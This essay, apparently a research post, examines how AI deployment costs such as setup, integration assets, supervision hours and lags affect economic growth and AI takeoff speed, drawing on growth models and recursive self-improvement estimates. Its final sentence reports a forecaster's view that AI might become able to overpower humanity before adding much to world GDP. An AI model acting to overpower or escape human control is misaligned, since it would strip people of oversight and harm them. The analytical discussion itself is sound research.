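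Finally, someone has to know whether the checker works. If another AI checks it, someone has to know whether that AI works too. People trust many instruments they don't understand because they have tested them on cases with known answers. The insurer could add deliberately wrong claims to the queue and count how many the checker catches, or have adjusters review 400 of the claims it approved, for the $6,000 estimated earlier. But a sample of 400 would almost certainly miss an error that happens once in 100,000 claims, even if that error cost the insurer millions.

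## AI labour compared with ordinary capital, and the effect on takeoff speed

Growth models usually count AI labour as capital, because firms can keep buying more of it. But economists use "capital" in two senses. In a simple growth model, it is a uniform stock that owners can put to any use at any moment. It can also mean a particular machine, such as one in a factory, that does one kind of work and loses value when sold into another industry. Chips alone come close to the first sense, but an AI worker, which also needs setup and supervision, doesn't fit either sense very well.

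Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the first sense. In their model, all capital, including compute, is a single good with one rental price. New capital arrives slowly in the years to 2030, so its owners earn a higher return for a while, but capital already in use can move to whichever task pays best. People move less easily between tasks. A software engineer who loses a job has to search for another and may find it hard to become an electrician.

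The paper's three scenarios put GDP in 2030 between 1.6% and 32% above the level without AI. Each scenario includes an assumption about how widely firms use AI on the tasks it affects. High setup costs would be a good reason to assume less use, but the model does not calculate use from setup costs.

### Aerospace machines at auction

*Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) studies how well machines move between uses through sales records from three aerospace plants in southern California. The plants closed or wound down in the 1990s, when military orders fell sharply after the Cold War. More than 1,000 buyers paid a total of $18.7 million for items ranging from cutting machines to cafeteria chairs. Ramey and Shapiro also knew the original price of 127 of the more valuable lots from one plant, so they could compare the sale price with the cost of replacing the equipment.

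On average, the equipment was worth 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. The loss was larger for more specialised machines, even after allowing for age:

| Equipment | Discount after allowing for age |
|---|---|
| Forklifts | 42% |
| Machine tools | 63% |
| Measuring instruments | 63% |
| Profilers | 84% |

Profilers are machines at least 75 feet long that carry large pieces of a fuselage or wing to the cutting area, a capability few other industries need. Ramey and Shapiro also describe an aerospace wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles per hour. Its new owner rented it for $900 an hour to customers such as bicycle helmet designers. Most of these customers needed only low speeds, so the tunnel's most expensive feature, its high wind speed, was worth nothing to them.

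Other aerospace firms bought 24% of the equipment by value, although the industry accounted for less than 1% of US spending on new equipment. Finding such buyers took time. One owner with plenty of cash spent four months on private sales before holding an auction. Aerospace firms bought two thirds of the equipment in those private sales by value, compared with only 10% in the public auctions. The plants had also run well below capacity for a long time before the sales.

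These discounts are probably larger than in an ordinary year, because the whole industry was shrinking and the most suitable buyers were also cutting back. The figures for profilers and forklifts come from only seven and six lots. Still, Ramey and Shapiro's results fit the literature on adjustment costs, which finds indirectly that firms invest as if reversing a decision were expensive. A firm that expects to lose most of a machine's value on resale has a reason to wait before buying it, or to pay for flexibility. One car factory told Ramey and Shapiro that it had paid 10% to 15% extra for machine tools that were easy to reconfigure.

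### Chips, integration assets and supervisors

The three things an AI worker needs differ from a profiler, and from each other:

| | Can the economy build up more? | Can it move to another task? | Can its owner copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiler | Yes | Yes, at a large loss | No |
| AI chip | Yes, as fast as chip factories allow | Yes, usually within minutes | No |
| Integration assets | Yes, mostly through staff time | Only in part | Yes, within a firm and for the same task |
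| Supervisor | Slowly, through training and experience | Yes, to a related field | No |

Chips come closest to the uniform capital assumed in growth models. Integration assets are nearly the opposite, since they are hard to move but easy to copy. Supervisors are people, so more investment can train them but can't increase their number much in a few years.

The share of value a firm loses when it moves its AI workers to another task depends on how much its chips are worth relative to its integration assets. At 50 cents of compute per claim, 100,000 claims a year use $50,000 of compute. If the chips are worth three times the yearly bill (an invented ratio), they are worth $150,000, the same as the setup in the earlier example. Moving to a completely unrelated task would wipe out the value of the setup but not the chips, a loss of 50%, which is between the losses for a forklift and a machine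 tool. For an insurer with a million claims a year and the same setup, the chips would be worth $1.5 million and the loss would be only 9%. AI labour is therefore more like the capital in growth models when firms use it on a large scale.

The comparison with a profiler makes AI look slightly worse than it should, because an aerospace firm that sells a profiler can no longer use it, while the insurer can recover the 50% if it returns to the old task.

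### Investment that looks like an expense

An insurer's accounts record the purchase of a machine as investment, but they record the 80 days its adjusters spend writing rules and labelling claims as wages. Official statistics therefore tend to miss much of this spending on integration assets. Economists call such spending complementary investment because the technology is of little use without it.

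Suppose a department's 20 adjusters settle 40,000 claims a year. In the first year of an AI project, five of them work only on setup, and the department settles 30,000 claims with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by a quarter. In the second year, all 20 work with the AI and settle 60,000 claims, so measured productivity is 50% above its original level. The first-year figure is too low because it leaves out the rules and tests that the five adjusters produced. The second-year figure overstates the adjusters' productivity because those rules and tests contribute to the output but aren't counted as an input. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and later rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve.

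Low productivity growth could therefore mean that AI isn't useful, or that firms are still preparing to use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

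The survey doesn't settle the question. A firm that has never tried AI would also report no effect, while a firm during a large setup project should see its productivity fall. A proper test would record the hours each firm spends on setup and check whether the firms that spent the most hours later had the largest productivity gains. If productivity at those firms stayed flat for years after setup ended, hidden investment would no longer be a good explanation.

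### A model with three inputs

A formula can combine compute, integration assets and supervision. For one task, the number of AI workers that produce accepted output is

N = min(C / R, A, H / h)

where "min" means the smallest of the three numbers. C / R is the number of AI workers that the compute can run, as in GATE. A is the number that integration assets allow. Copying is nearly free within a firm, so A is simply the amount of work, measured in AI workers, at firms that have finished their setup. H is the number of hours that supervisors can work in a year, and h is the number of those hours that one AI worker needs.

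If a million supervisors each work 2,000 hours a year, the total supervision time, H, is 2 billion hours a year. If each AI worker needs 100 hours of supervision a year, the supervisors can handle 20 million AI workers. Any chips beyond those needed to run that many workers have to be used for something else or stand idle.

The limiting input can change as AI spreads. In this invented example, compute triples each year, firms increase the amount of work they have set up by half each year, and supervision stays the same (all figures in millions of AI workers):

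| Year | Compute allows | Integration assets allow | Supervision allows | AI workers at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 135 | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 405 | 41 | 20 | 20 |

At first, counting chips gives the right answer. By year 4, it overstates the number of AI workers about 20 times.

The ceiling of 20 million AI workers can rise only if there are more supervisors or each worker needs less supervision. Adjusters whose routine work AI has taken over could become supervisors, but this would add supervisors only until everyone suitable has moved. For the ceiling to keep up with compute that triples every year, the supervision each AI worker needs would have to fall by two thirds a year, from 100 hours to a little over one hour after four years.

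That is a steep fall, but it is possible. A firm that checks a fixed sample of 400 claims uses the same number of hours however many AI workers it has. Firms can also use spare compute for checking. Suppose there is enough compute for 60 million AI workers but enough supervision for only 20 million. Having a second AI check each worker's output might double the compute per worker and halve the human hours. There would then be enough compute for 30 million workers and enough supervision for 40 million, so 30 million could work. The formula treats the three inputs as if none could replace another, which makes the ceiling look more rigid than it is. How far compute can replace supervision depends on whether AI checkers catch the errors that matter.

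### A loss, a delay or a ceiling

Non-compute costs can slow a takeoff in three ways. The mildest is a one-off loss of output, such as when an AI worker produces nothing for five weeks during a move. Even if a third of all AI workers moved every year, the loss would be only about 3% of all AI workers' yearly output. As long as that share stayed constant, output would be about 3% lower but would grow at the same rate.

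A delay matters more when compute is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chips increase by a factor of 3.3 a year. If compute triples each year and new compute takes a year to start useful work, only a third of it is at work at any moment. The amount at work still triples every year, just a year late. A constant lag therefore lowers the level without changing the growth rate. (One year for all new compute is pessimistic, because chips that join a task firms have already set up can start almost at once.)

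The result changes if the output of AI workers pays for the next chips, because the chips that are waiting earn nothing. Let a be the growth rate of compute without a lag, L the lag in years, and g the growth rate with the lag. If the only money for new chips comes from chips at work, then

g = a × e^(−gL)

With a chosen so that compute triples each year without a lag, this gives:

| Lag | Share of compute at work, if outsiders fund the chips | Yearly growth of compute, if AI output funds them |
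|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.0 times |
| 3 months | 76% | 2.4 times |
| 6 months | 58% | 2.1 times |
| 1 year | 33% | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 11% | 1.6 times |

With outside funding, installed compute grows a hundredfold in 4.2 years regardless of the lag. If growth depends on reinvestment, a one-year lag extends this to 7.7 years.

At present the first case is closer to reality. According to Cunningham and colleagues, investors who expect large profits later pay for most of the AI companies' spending, so the companies can order chips before the revenue arrives. Those investors will eventually want revenue, though. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that, if AI progress continues to need more compute, even minor frictions in deployment will slow the growth of revenue and therefore of compute.

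Lags can also change during a takeoff. If the one-year lag fell to six months over the course of a year, compute at work would grow 5.2-fold that year instead of threefold, as firms caught up with the backlog. If the lag instead rose to 18 months, it would grow only 1.7-fold.

A ceiling is the most serious of the three, because growth in compute alone can't overcome it. Once supervision limits every task, more chips don't increase output, so companies have little reason to buy them. But a high ceiling still leaves room for a lot of growth before it takes effect. If each person in a department of 50 supervised 20 AI workers, the department could do the work of 1,000 people.

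### Davidson's correction

After running his simulations, Davidson lengthened his takeoff forecast by about 30% to allow for lags in using AI in AI research, delays in moving people to other work, and unmodelled work such as gathering data. He did not estimate these separately, so the 30% can't be used as an estimate of setup or supervision costs. It is a judgement from 2023, and he described his probabilities as "massively in flux".

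Davidson's median forecast barely changed as a result. In the simulations, AI takes a median of 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His own median is 3 years, because he also raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year by about ten percentage points to allow for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The slow end of the forecast changed much more, with the 80th percentile rising from 7.6 years to 10 and the 90th from 12.5 to 20.

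Deployment lags can even make a takeoff faster, if weaker AI takes longer to deploy than stronger AI. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030, but firms need four years to put it to use. By 2036, better AI can do all of them, and firms need only one year to deploy it because it does most of its own setup. AI capability takes six years to go from 20% to 100% of these tasks, but actual use takes only three, from 2034 to 2037, so people who watched only the economy would see a late and very rapid change.

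Davidson generally expects AI's effect on the world to grow more slowly than its capabilities, partly because people will be cautious about deploying it. AI well above human intelligence would be an exception, because it might remove the delays itself.

### GATE with more frictions

Epoch AI has tested how much friction it takes to slow growth in the GATE model. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. They consider the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, so they ran it again with GATE's three optional frictions: AI developers do too little research, people whose task AI takes over never move to another, and investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.

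With all three, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century. Growth exceeds 30% around full automation.

This result shows that GATE's fast growth doesn't depend on perfect foresight or on people changing jobs easily. It is weak evidence about setup and supervision, because none of the three frictions makes it harder to put compute to work. In GATE, "automated" also means only that AI can do the task. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model leaves out the spread of technology through the economy. They worry that modellers could keep adding bottlenecks until they get the answer they want. That concern is fair for invented frictions, but researchers can measure hours of setup and review.

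A rough calculation with GATE's formula for combining tasks suggests which costs would matter most. The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally important, ρ has its default value of −0.65, and people stay in their present tasks. It also assumes that AI can do 40% of tasks, with up to 100 AI workers for each person who did them before.

| Situation | Total work, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
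| No non-compute limits | 2.09 times |
| A third as many AI workers on the same tasks | 1.98 times |
| Supervision limits each task to 20 AI workers per person | 1.91 times |
| Firms have set up AI for only 30% of tasks | 1.68 times |

Losing two thirds of the AI workers lowers total work by only 5%, because the automated tasks already have plenty of labour and the tasks still done by humans limit the total. Leaving a quarter of the tasks without setup lowers total work by 20%. During partial automation, slow setup of new tasks therefore reduces total work more than a shortage of AI workers on tasks that are already automated.

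The supervision ceiling reduces total work by only 9% at this stage, because the remaining human tasks already limit it. Full automation would remove that limit, and total work would then be 20 times its original level with the ceiling and 100 times without it.

A shortage of machines could limit the economy before the need for supervision does. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing every cognitive task would raise GDP only about sixfold if the economy had no more machines than before. If that is right, 20 AI workers per person might be more than the economy could use at first.

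### Is AI research an exception?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. Integration costs and the survey of executives fit this view fairly well. However, a lag of constant length wouldn't keep growth slow forever. If capabilities improved rapidly, growth would stay slow only if lags lengthened as AI took on harder work, or if some ceiling stayed in place. AI that does its own setup would shorten the lags.

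People who expect a fast takeoff can accept that insurers will adopt AI slowly, because their argument only requires AI to speed up AI research. Davidson expects short lags there. The developer already has the model, the chips and the engineers.

OpenAI has reallocated compute quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny, and the rise could have been from 0.1% to 10%, for example. Still, this is better evidence for rapid reallocation than anything in the surveys of ordinary firms.

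Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI research could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Based on past data, making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises the score by one point. They assume that 15% more research effort makes algorithms 15% more efficient, because both have been growing about threefold a year. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

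They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% for each point Claude's score rises. When Claude Code came out in February 2025, the benefit was not clearly above zero. Claude's score has risen by about 16 points since then, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers, because it relies on the engineers' own estimates. If they answered accurately, it already allows for the time they spent instructing and checking Claude, so that time doesn't need to be deducted again. But the return per point is rising. Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold gain, although the measured pace of progress only doubled.

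This estimate also leaves out the money AI earns in the wider economy, which pays for chips and data. When Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops, the combined strength of all the loops has to exceed 1. At research returns of 9% per point, the research loop contributes about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to add more than about 0.4. High deployment costs would make that less likely. If research returns reached 15% per point, the research loop would be strong enough without the economic loops.

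In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call its calibration "very loose". They discuss several bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One possible bottleneck is compute for experiments. Final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an estimate in the paper, and experiments used most of the rest. AI researchers that produce ten times as many ideas still need chips to test them. AI research may therefore be short of compute, the one input that takeoff models already include.

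AI may also improve only part of the research. If training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces one of them to almost no compute, the total compute falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and so far reaches only the low-hanging fruit. On this view, AI research could have a burst of progress that ends when the easy improvements run out.

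The three-input formula gives a similar division. If a program can check the result, h is close to zero and supervision imposes almost no limit. But h is large when a person has to judge a research plan, and a developer with millions of AI researchers would have only a few thousand people to direct them.

Delays inside the AI developer can also slow takeoff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models improvements that compound from one generation of AI to the next, and lists the length of the development cycle among the quantities researchers should measure. Suppose each generation makes research 10% more productive. A new generation every six months would raise productivity by 77% over three years, but by only 46% if testing and security work stretched the cycle to nine months.

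The slow view of the economy and the fast view of AI research could both be right. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration, in easily checked work such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, AI could become far more capable while most insurers were still writing rules for food claims. Davidson thinks it plausible that, because of deployment lags, AI will be able to overpower humanity before it has added even $10 trillion a year to world GDP. High setup costs would then have delayed the economic benefits, which would have been one of the clearest warnings of how capable AI had become.
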